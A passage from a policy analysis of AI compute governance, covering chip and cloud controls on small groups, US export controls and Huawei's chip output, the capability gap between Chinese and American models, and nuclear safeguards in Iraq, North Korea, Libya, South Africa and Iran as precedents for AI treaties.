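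Barnett judges five of the obstacles almost impossible to reverse. People cannot unlearn a more efficient training method, or a wholly new way of building AI that needs little compute. The other three concern dangerous models, which someone might create, release to the public or allow to spread by themselves across the internet. The political obstacles are easier to undo, since a state that refuses inspections this year could accept them after a frightening accident.

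Barnett argues that creating a dangerous model causes problems even if its developer never releases it. Large training runs leave copies of the model on many chips and save earlier versions, so no developer could prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy. Governments would then have to monitor models being run as well as trained, which means watching even small clusters.

Chip sales to small buyers are one of Barnett's main concerns. Barnett says governments should limit these sales and encourage small buyers to rent through the cloud, where the chips stay in large data centres that officials can find. A cloud provider could then cut off a rogue group's access. Renting would also make universities and start-ups more dependent on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that registering clusters by size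 is not enough without chip tracking and limits on memory.

Falling compute needs could eventually make even this system ineffective. Barnett concedes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Slowing this decline would mean restricting research, as the draft treaty proposes, and that is much harder to enforce than a limit on hardware. Barnett sees some hope in how few people can advance the best models, although AI systems able to do the research would remove that advantage.

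The case for acting early depends on how one weighs certain losses against an uncertain danger. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first that governments regret. That uncertainty is a good reason to start tracking chips, which is fairly cheap and commits governments to little else, but a weaker reason to restrict research or harmless releases, which would cause immediate and much larger losses.

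### Which point binds a small group

Chip sales are the enforcement point that binds a group that wants to train its own model, provided that someone checks domestic buyers as well as exports. Cloud checks extend the control to groups that rent chips. Both become less effective as the number of chips needed falls towards what an ordinary small business might buy. On the table's estimates, governments have between one and nine years before sixteen chips are enough for a group to train a model with this capability, depending mostly on the rate of progress and on how much compute the capability takes today.

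For almost everything else a small group might do with AI, the enforcement point that binds is the developer's decision to release the weights. The developer's security is part of the same control, because thieves could otherwise release the weights themselves. The developer's regulator therefore has some influence over rogue groups it could never find. A requirement for approval before release, like the one in the MONITOR Act, could deny a group in another country a model that it could neither build nor steal. It would not bind developers in countries without such a law.

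Chip sales still matter after a model is released, because running it on a large scale takes a lot of hardware. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that most actors cannot afford the specialised computers this requires. This limits a group that wants thousands of AI agents attacking computer networks at once, but a group that wants step-by-step help with one weapon needs only a single copy of the model.

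### Whether small groups will stay behind

Kryś and colleagues are less worried than Barnett about small developers catching up. They expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because those companies can adopt any efficient method a small group discovers and apply it to far more chips. The fast memory that advanced chips need is also expensive. They write that governments may not need to intervene at all if small developers stay well behind and the world develops good enough defences.

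The first half of this argument is persuasive, because a group with sixteen chips will not overtake OpenAI. But a group that lags behind the leaders can be dangerous, since a model that can help design a pathogen is no less dangerous when a better model appears elsewhere. The leaders' advantage does give companies and governments time to use the stronger models to find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker ones.

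How much time defenders have depends on whether the group trains its own model or downloads one. In the threefold example, they have three and a half years before the group can begin its training run, and at twentyfold they have about sixteen months. If a developer releases an equally capable open model, they may have only a few months. Software companies can issue a repair in days, although many customers take far longer to install it. Vaccines and hospital capacity take years to build up, so defences are more likely to keep pace with cyber-attacks than with biological weapons. Kryś and colleagues make good defences a condition of leaving small developers alone, but do not argue that the world will have them in time.

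## China's response to American chip controls

A state, unlike a small group, can respond to a supply control by funding its own chip industry and ordering its companies to use the chips it makes. The United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips since October 2022, and China has not agreed by treaty to limit its AI development. China is therefore the best evidence of what supply controls alone can do to a government. It is imperfect evidence about a state determined to break an agreement, because China has not made one.

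### Four years of controls and reversals

The first rules, of 7 October 2022, barred Nvidia from selling China its A100 or H100 without a licence and restricted what American companies could supply to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands, where other leading makers of chipmaking machines are based, added their own restrictions in 2023.

The chip rule caught only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed and slowed the connections. It could legally sell the resulting H800 to China until October 2023, when BIS dropped the connection test and set its limits by total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but faster memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that Nvidia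 legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s.

In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without enough HBM, a fast processor is idle much of the time.

American policy then changed direction several times. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped chip sales to most countries, partly to keep chips from reaching China through them, but the Trump administration dropped it in May. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, and in July it said it would grant the licences. In December President Trump announced that China could buy the more powerful H200, and BIS put this into effect with a rule in January 2026. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the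 rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. Chinese customs officials at first blocked the H200s, according to reports cited by TIME.

### Stockpiling before the deadlines

Chinese companies bought heavily before the controls took effect. By Epoch AI's count, they had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM by the time of the December 2024 rule, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

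Huawei also had a stockpile of processors. American rules had cut it off from TSMC years earlier, but it still obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made by TSMC, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. That was enough for about 1.4 million Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip of 2025, which uses two dies.

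A stockpile delays the effect of a control, so factory output is a misleading measure of the control while the stockpile lasts. Much of Huawei's apparent success in 2025 came from foreign parts. Epoch expects the stockpiled memory to run out in 2026, so the December 2024 rule is only now nearing its full effect.

### What Huawei can make

Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Each Ascend is also much weaker than an Nvidia chip. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 against Nvidia's 23 million, or just under 4 percent. The top of Epoch's range is 6 percent.

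One reason is that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, which is slow. JP Morgan estimates that a Huawei Ascend chip takes about eight months to make from a blank wafer, compared with three for similar TSMC chips, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*. SMIC also has a lower yield than TSMC, meaning a smaller share of its chips work.

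Yield matters most for large chips. If defects fall at random on a wafer with density *D*, the chance that a die of area *A* has none is e^(−*DA*). At an illustrative density of 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 14 percent of dies the size of those in the 910C (6.65 square centimetres) have no defects. For dies of 4 square centimetres, about the size in the newer Ascend 950, the share is 30 percent, so the same wafer gives more than twice as much usable silicon. Epoch thinks this is probably why Huawei moved to smaller dies. Real yields are higher than the formula predicts, because makers can switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the rest.

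Memory is now a tighter limit than processors, however, as Epoch's estimate of the 2026 mix shows. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and its baseline forecast for Ascend needs at most 20,000. Huawei must share those wafers with makers of phone chips and with rivals such as Cambricon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

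| Ascend chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

If each 950 counts as half an H100, as Epoch estimates, about 44 percent of this compute depends on foreign memory. The chips with Chinese memory total roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output. Most of them use the slower kind of memory, which suits only some kinds of work.

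China's main memory maker, CXMT, is expanding fast. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis figures in which the wafers CXMT allocates to HBM rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly eight times what Chinese HBM supports in 2026. But Nvidia's output would be approaching 100 million, so Huawei's would still be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, which Epoch calls implausible, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

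By then, the weakness of each Chinese chip will matter more than the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per unit of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits vertically to make up for SMIC's coarser printing, but the first Ascend chip built that way is not due until 2030.

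China could do better than these forecasts. In Epoch's optimistic case, which assumes more memory production than analysts expect, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but close to the 15 million or so that Epoch recently counted worldwide.

### Who supplies the Chinese market

The research firm TrendForce projected in December 2025 that China's high-end AI chip market would grow by more than 60 percent in 2026 and that Chinese suppliers would take about half of it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that projection and puts Nvidia's share at zero. If Nvidia's share is still zero, the Chinese share of legal sales is probably above half.

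Huawei could hold the entire Chinese market while buyers remained short of computing power, because market share doesn't measure how much computing they get. Beijing also caused part of the rise in market share, because when customs officers turn away Nvidia's H200 chips, buyers have little choice but Huawei and its Chinese rivals. The Institute for Progress expects Beijing to create demand for domestic chips by restricting American ones, whatever Washington decides to sell.

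### Training with less compute

Chinese developers have also managed with fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that most of the leading Chinese open-weight models of 2025 were trained with between 3.4 × 10^24 and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145 on Epoch's capability index against GPT-5's 150, with about a sixteenth of the estimated training compute.

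Models in that range fall below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator relying on compute alone would have missed some of the most capable models in China.

Good engineering explains much of China's efficiency, and distillation may explain some of the rest. In the commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) recalls Anthropic's claim in February that groups linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies have not publicly confirmed the details, and outsiders cannot tell how much the exchanges improved their models. If distillation helped a lot, part of China's efficiency depends on access that American companies are now trying to cut off.

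Chinese laboratories also still prefer Nvidia's hardware for training. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. This may be changing. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

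### The gap in compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China made itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, a falling share. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which by Epoch's median estimate made up about a third of China's total compute.

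Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the computing equipment at Horinger draws 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That is about 65 percent more than a server of actual H100s needs per chip.

The controls caused only part of the gap. American companies would have bought more chips even without them, because they have more money. Epoch's figures show that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

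What China might buy without the controls indicates how much they withheld. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that a sale of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a sale of that size would more than double its stock in a year.

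### The gap in months

The gap between models is much smaller, and estimates of it depend on who does the measuring. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models on benchmarks it chooses in advance, some of them private. Both CAISI and the Chinese developers who publish their own scores have a national interest in the results.

| Measure | Chinese model or period | Gap behind American models |
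|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability index | 2023 onwards | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 2 months |
| CAISI, same model | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking tasks only | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |

The two figures for GLM-5.2, a model made by the Beijing company Z.ai, come from comparing release dates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as a model OpenAI had released the previous December.

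Other measures express the gap as a difference in scores, which makes China look much closer to the US. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a 2.7 percent gap from Stanford's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent in October.

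Scores can converge because the test is too easy. In tests by CAISI (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered 90 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 96 percent. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

A public ranking changed for the same reason at the end of October, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis made its index harder. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped from fourth place in the world to twelfth, scoring 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. 祁 thinks the harder version is more reasonable because it gives more weight to long, difficult work than to knowledge.

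Moonshot's Kimi K3 also clearly trailed the best American models in hacking tests. In July, British and American government testers had it attempt a simulated attack on a company network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that, on a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. Still, K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten tries, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it.

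Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate for late 2026. The upper end matches Ahmed's (2026) warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

The calculation for the group with sixteen chips can be used to check roughly how much of this lag the compute gap explains. A developer with a seventh of a rival's compute has to wait log(7) ÷ log(*g*) years for better methods to make up the difference, where *g* is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. That is 21 months if *g* is 3, 13 months if it is 6 and 10 months if it is 10. The measured lag is shorter than any of these. National totals are a crude guide to what one laboratory can use, and much American compute serves customers around the world. Chinese laboratories also copy published methods, which saves them the work of finding out what works.

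Some of the seven-to-one ratio would exist without controls, so the controls probably account for only part of the six to nine months, though nobody has directly measured how much.

### Lasting shortage or faster self-sufficiency

Janet Egan, who co-wrote a CNAS report on the H200 decision, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on China's AI progress. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the shortage to get worse because Chinese demand is growing faster than Chinese supply. It says that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's. That looks exaggerated, since Epoch estimates Huawei's output at nearly 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, but Epoch agrees about the direction.

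The opposing view is that the controls gave Huawei customers it could not have won on merit. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster Chinese chip production and suggests that scarcity pushed Chinese developers into many of the efficiency methods they now publish. Epoch describes how the controls could keep helping Huawei. Laboratories that have to use its Ascend chips find faults in the software, Huawei fixes them, and the next laboratory has an easier time. Nvidia built much of its software lead with its customers in the same way.

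The timing does not prove that the controls caused the growth. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first controls, and would have kept funding the industry without them. But a captive market surely helped the industry grow.

The two views are compatible because controls on chips have a different effect from controls on chipmaking machines and memory. Banning Nvidia's chips creates demand for Huawei's, while the other controls stop Huawei from meeting that demand. China can therefore become more self-sufficient by market share and still be short of compute, which is roughly its position in 2026. Selling China the machines while banning the chips would be the worst combination for Washington, because it would create demand for Huawei's chips and help Huawei meet it. Selling the chips while withholding the machines, as the H200 decision does,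 eases China's shortage now but leaves Huawei's production limits in place.

The shortage may also become more harmful. 祁 argues that American companies now use their best models to build the next ones, so a lead in capability could become a lead in research speed, though 祁 accepts that the evidence does not yet show this. Training models to act as agents also takes huge numbers of trial runs, which clever model design cannot fully replace.

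### Rules that only Beijing can enforce

For Beijing, Chinese developers are law-abiding firms, because their staff and assets are within its reach. They need official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance. Beijing also blocked a purchase that both the American government and the Chinese buyers wanted when its customs officers stopped the H200s.

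No foreign government can order the Chinese state to stop a training run in China. The European Commission can fine a Chinese company that sells models in Europe, and BIS can refuse to license its suppliers. Other governments can make such a run more expensive or negotiate with Beijing. If Beijing agreed to a limit, it could enforce it on Chinese companies with tools it already uses, but so far it has used them mainly to control content and keep technology in the country, not to restrict how much compute a developer trains with.

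### How far delay counts

Supply controls can bind states, in the sense used here of seriously delaying a project, and they have plainly done so to China's chipmaking. They have kept Huawei three to four years behind Nvidia in chip performance and kept China's share of the world's compute small, which limits how many users Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run.

The chip shortage is much less of a constraint if the project is one dangerous model. At 40 percent of full speed, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days and 5 × 10^26 in about six months. The larger figure is Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run in its 2025 data. DeepSeek's trouble with Ascend suggests that a real run would take longer. But a government that gave one project priority over every other user could wait, and Horinger is one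 site in a country with perhaps two million H100-equivalents.

China is also the hardest country to constrain with supply controls. Few governments have domestic companies like SMIC and Huawei, and one without them would depend on chips it had already bought, rented or smuggled.

Any delay the controls cause lasts only as long as the supplying countries maintain them. Washington reversed its restriction on the H20 chip within three months, without any concession from Beijing on how it develops AI.

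## Nuclear safeguards in Iraq and North Korea, and the Khan network

A government can impose export controls on another state without its consent, whereas a treaty needs that state's agreement but can give outsiders the right to carry out inspections there. Proposals for AI treaties usually borrow from nuclear safeguards, the inspections meant to keep civilian uranium and plutonium out of bombs. Governments have run these inspections for more than fifty years, and several states have cheated.

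An enforcement system can *detect* a state's forbidden programme, *delay* it, *persuade* the government to give it up, or *compel* the government to stop. A system that is good at one of these may be useless at another.

### What the inspectors check

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. It let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep them, in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any, and kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

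The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. The treaty article quoted in North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA requires "each non-nuclear-weapon State Party" to accept them. Each of these states declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material and compare the results with the state's accounts to see whether any is missing.

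For the first two decades, inspectors checked little beyond what states had declared. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), who then ran the IAEA's Iraq office, blames a general belief that treaty members would keep their word. The IAEA could in theory demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared site. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), a former inspector, counts only two uses of this power, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Kelley thinks the IAEA has in practice forfeited the right by not using it, because such a demand can set off a diplomatic crisis.

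### Iraq's secret programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. They saw two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, estimates that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq was working on a bomb in other buildings there and at other sites, and the IAEA failed to notice for a decade.

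Iraq's nuclear programme came to light because the country lost a war. After a coalition led by the United States drove Iraqi troops out of Kuwait in early 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to admit inspectors as a condition of the ceasefire. The inspectors could go anywhere and question anyone. Iraq still declared at first that it had no material usable in nuclear weapons.

The first inspection team arrived in May and found wrecked buildings already stripped of equipment. Soon after it left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. A second team went looking for the discs. Iraqi soldiers turned it away from one camp, and it later arrived unannounced at the gates of another. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment.

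The discs were magnets for enriching uranium by a method the United States had abandoned in the 1940s. In July Iraq admitted to three enrichment programmes and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, counts thirty sites of nuclear activity in Iraq. The government had declared one of them.

The IAEA had largely finished destroying or removing Iraq's nuclear programme by early 1994. Kelley estimates that inspectors spent about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995, not counting the large UN staff who supplied their vehicles, radios and medics. Sanctions meanwhile made it hard for Iraq to buy replacements.

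In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. It was right, but the United States and its allies invaded within two weeks. That makes it harder for any future inspectorate to persuade a suspicious government that compliance will protect it from attack.

In response to the discovery of 1991, the IAEA's members wrote the Additional Protocol and adopted it in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare more of its nuclear activities and open more places to inspectors. Baute believes that with these powers the IAEA would have stopped Iraq from hiding most of its work at Tuwaitha. This is plausible for buildings a short walk from the inspected reactors, but less so for sites in the desert. The protocol is voluntary, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes, so a government that plans to cheat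 can decline it.

### North Korea's false report

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 and should have accepted inspections within 18 months, but took more than six years. In May 1992 it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, including less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990.

The inspectors soon had reason to doubt North Korea's declaration. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) describes how laboratory analysis pointed to several operations and therefore to more plutonium, though nobody could tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. American satellite images also showed two buildings of the kind used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had left them off its list and planted trees to disguise them.

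The IAEA demanded a special inspection of both buildings. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA reported the breach to the Security Council, which voted to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect, but kept obstructing inspectors. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed the evidence of how much plutonium it had made.

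When the United States proposed sanctions that June, North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and by October the two governments had reached a deal called the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme while inspectors monitored the freeze. An American-led consortium would build it two modern power reactors, at a cost of about $4 billion, and supply heavy oil until the reactors were ready.

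As critics said, the United States was paying North Korea to stop doing what it had already promised not to do, but the freeze delayed plutonium production for years. One of the frozen reactors, due for completion in 1995, could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year. Had it run from 1996 until the freeze collapsed at the end of 2002, it would have made enough for 35 to 70 warheads, although a new reactor would probably not have run so smoothly.

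North Korea meanwhile turned to uranium. In October 2002 American officials said that it had admitted to a secret enrichment programme, and the consortium stopped its oil shipments. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) reports that North Korea began cutting the seals on its plants and disabling the cameras on 22 December, and ordered the inspectors out five days later. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, claiming that it needed to give only one more day's notice, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

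Inspectors detected North Korea's false report within months, and fourteen years then passed before the country tested a nuclear weapon. The failure was in how governments responded. In 1997, Fischer already thought the Security Council was reluctant to act on violations that the IAEA reported. Its members had reason for caution, because North Korea threatened war and no critic of the 1994 deal had offered a credible alternative.

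Inspectors later returned for a time, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that the IAEA now relies on satellite images and open sources. These can show new construction. In November 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that North Korea had extended an enrichment plant, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

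### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

North Korea got some of its enrichment technology from a private seller, Abdul Qadeer Khan. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm involved in making centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 supplier companies. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme and later sold the technology to other governments.

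The Khan network supplied Iran with centrifuge drawings and samples in the late 1980s, and North Korea with about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. Libya ordered far more, and *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a plan for a Libyan plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which needed about a million parts. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts, and the network shipped them through Dubai. Khan also supplied Libya with uranium gas and a bomb design.

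American and British intelligence had people inside the network. In October 2003 American and Italian officials had a German ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where they removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. IAEA officials told the Arms Control Association that another container of parts on the same ship had escaped notice. Libya renounced its programme in December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in early 2004.

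It is hard to say how much the seizure persuaded Libya. RUSI thinks it strengthened the American and British position in negotiations already under way, because it proved how much they knew. Kelley emphasises the invasion of Iraq that spring and the poor state of the programme. Much of Khan's equipment had barely been unpacked. Libya also wanted the United States to lift its sanctions. A government with a working enrichment plant and less to gain from trade might have ignored the loss of one cargo.

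The NPT did little to constrain the Khan network. Pakistan was not a member, the suppliers were private companies, and the treaty's inspectors count nuclear material at declared sites but do not track machine parts, such as those stored in a Dubai warehouse. In April 2004 the Security Council tried to fill this gap with Resolution 1540, which obliges every state, including those outside the treaty, to outlaw private efforts to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, secure dangerous materials, and control exports and borders. The Chemical Weapons Convention already required something similar of its members for chemical weapons. A committee collects reports from governments on Resolution 1540, but it cannot inspect a country or punish one that fails to act.

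Nobody has found another network like Khan's since. Resolution 1540 and the intelligence services may have helped prevent one, but Iran and North Korea also no longer needed a private supplier. RUSI reports that both have bought extensively for themselves on the international market, using methods that Khan developed. Their success suggests that supply controls work better against a private seller than against a government that keeps buying.

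A similar resolution would help with chips. Singapore, which does not enforce American export controls, would have to enforce a Security Council order. But China can veto such an order and would have no reason to allow one aimed at its own chip purchases. A resolution that only required states to keep large numbers of chips away from private groups would have a better chance of passing.

### South Africa's renunciation

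South Africa is the best example of inspectors confirming that a state has given up nuclear weapons. It secretly built seven nuclear devices and had dismantled them by the time it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. In 1993 it announced this and invited the IAEA to see everything connected with the programme, though it had no legal duty to do so.

Because South Africa's government cooperated, investigating the weapons took about 30 person-days in the field, by Kelley's account, although checking the uranium took hundreds more. Inspectors drove rental cars and chose their own hotels. They understood the main facts within six months, but the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium, under inspection, and has used it to make medical isotopes.

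South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons because its leaders decided, during a period of radical political change, that the weapons no longer served the country. IAEA inspections did not cause the disarmament, but they gave the leaders a way to prove it to governments that had good reason to be suspicious. Even so, South Africa put its foreign suppliers and military delivery systems off limits.

### Iran in 2026

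Iran, an early customer of Khan's, still belongs to the treaty and must accept inspections. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and destroyed or badly damaged its three known working enrichment plants. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since.

On 12 June 2025, Iran had also told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

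The larger worry is Iran's highly enriched uranium. *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (International Business Times, 2026) puts the stock at 441 kilograms. By the IAEA's usual measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran has not said what happened to the uranium, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

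In November 2025 inspectors were back at many of the sites that the bombing had missed, according to the IAEA (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes a June memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive some sanctions. A week later Grossi expected inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). By that autumn they were inspecting only one site, an undamaged power station. By November there was no final deal, and President Trump had said none was needed.

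In September, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In late November, the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided to leave, according to *Fars* (2026), a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta. The argument for withdrawal is hard to dismiss, because Israel never joined the treaty and bombed Iran, a member that was still admitting inspectors. But Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what its power station needed.

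### What each tool achieved

| Tool | Detecting | Delaying | Persuading | Compelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty inspections | North Korea's false report, but not Iraq's programme before 1991 | Monitoring of North Korea's freeze | Proof of South Africa's disarmament | None |
| Supply control | Evidence of Libya's orders | Lost parts for Libya, modest effect on Iran and North Korea | Pressure on Libya in negotiations | None |
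| Sanctions | None | Fewer imports for Iraq after 1991 | Hope of relief for Libya | Added pressure on Iraq, but threat of war from North Korea |
| Force | Access to Iraq, loss of access to Iran | Destroyed plants in Iraq and Iran | Fear in Libya after the invasion of Iraq | Iraq's acceptance of inspections, but not Iran's |

Incentives belong alongside these tools. North Korea's plutonium freeze was the longest delay in these cases that did not depend on war, and other governments obtained it by promising reactors, oil and better relations.

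The claim that only treaties with verification bind states therefore overstates the effect of treaties. Inspections alone did not stop any of these five governments, but they gave other states a reason to act and, in 1994, something to bargain over. They also made an agreement possible, because the United States would hardly have paid for a freeze that nobody could check.

These hard cases, however, make the treaty look worse than it is. Most states have never tried to build a bomb. Kelley notes that some ended weapons research before joining the treaty, and that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the arsenals they inherited from the Soviet Union. Many states would have stayed out of the arms race even without the treaty, but a government is more likely to hold back if it can check that its neighbour is doing the same.

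### Fissile material and AI chips

Large AI programmes and nuclear programmes both depend on scarce equipment and conspicuous buildings, and cheats evade controls on them in similar ways. Khan's network moved parts through Malaysia and Dubai, much as smugglers now move servers through South-east Asia. Iraq's undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha suggest that inspecting only registered data centres could miss violations.

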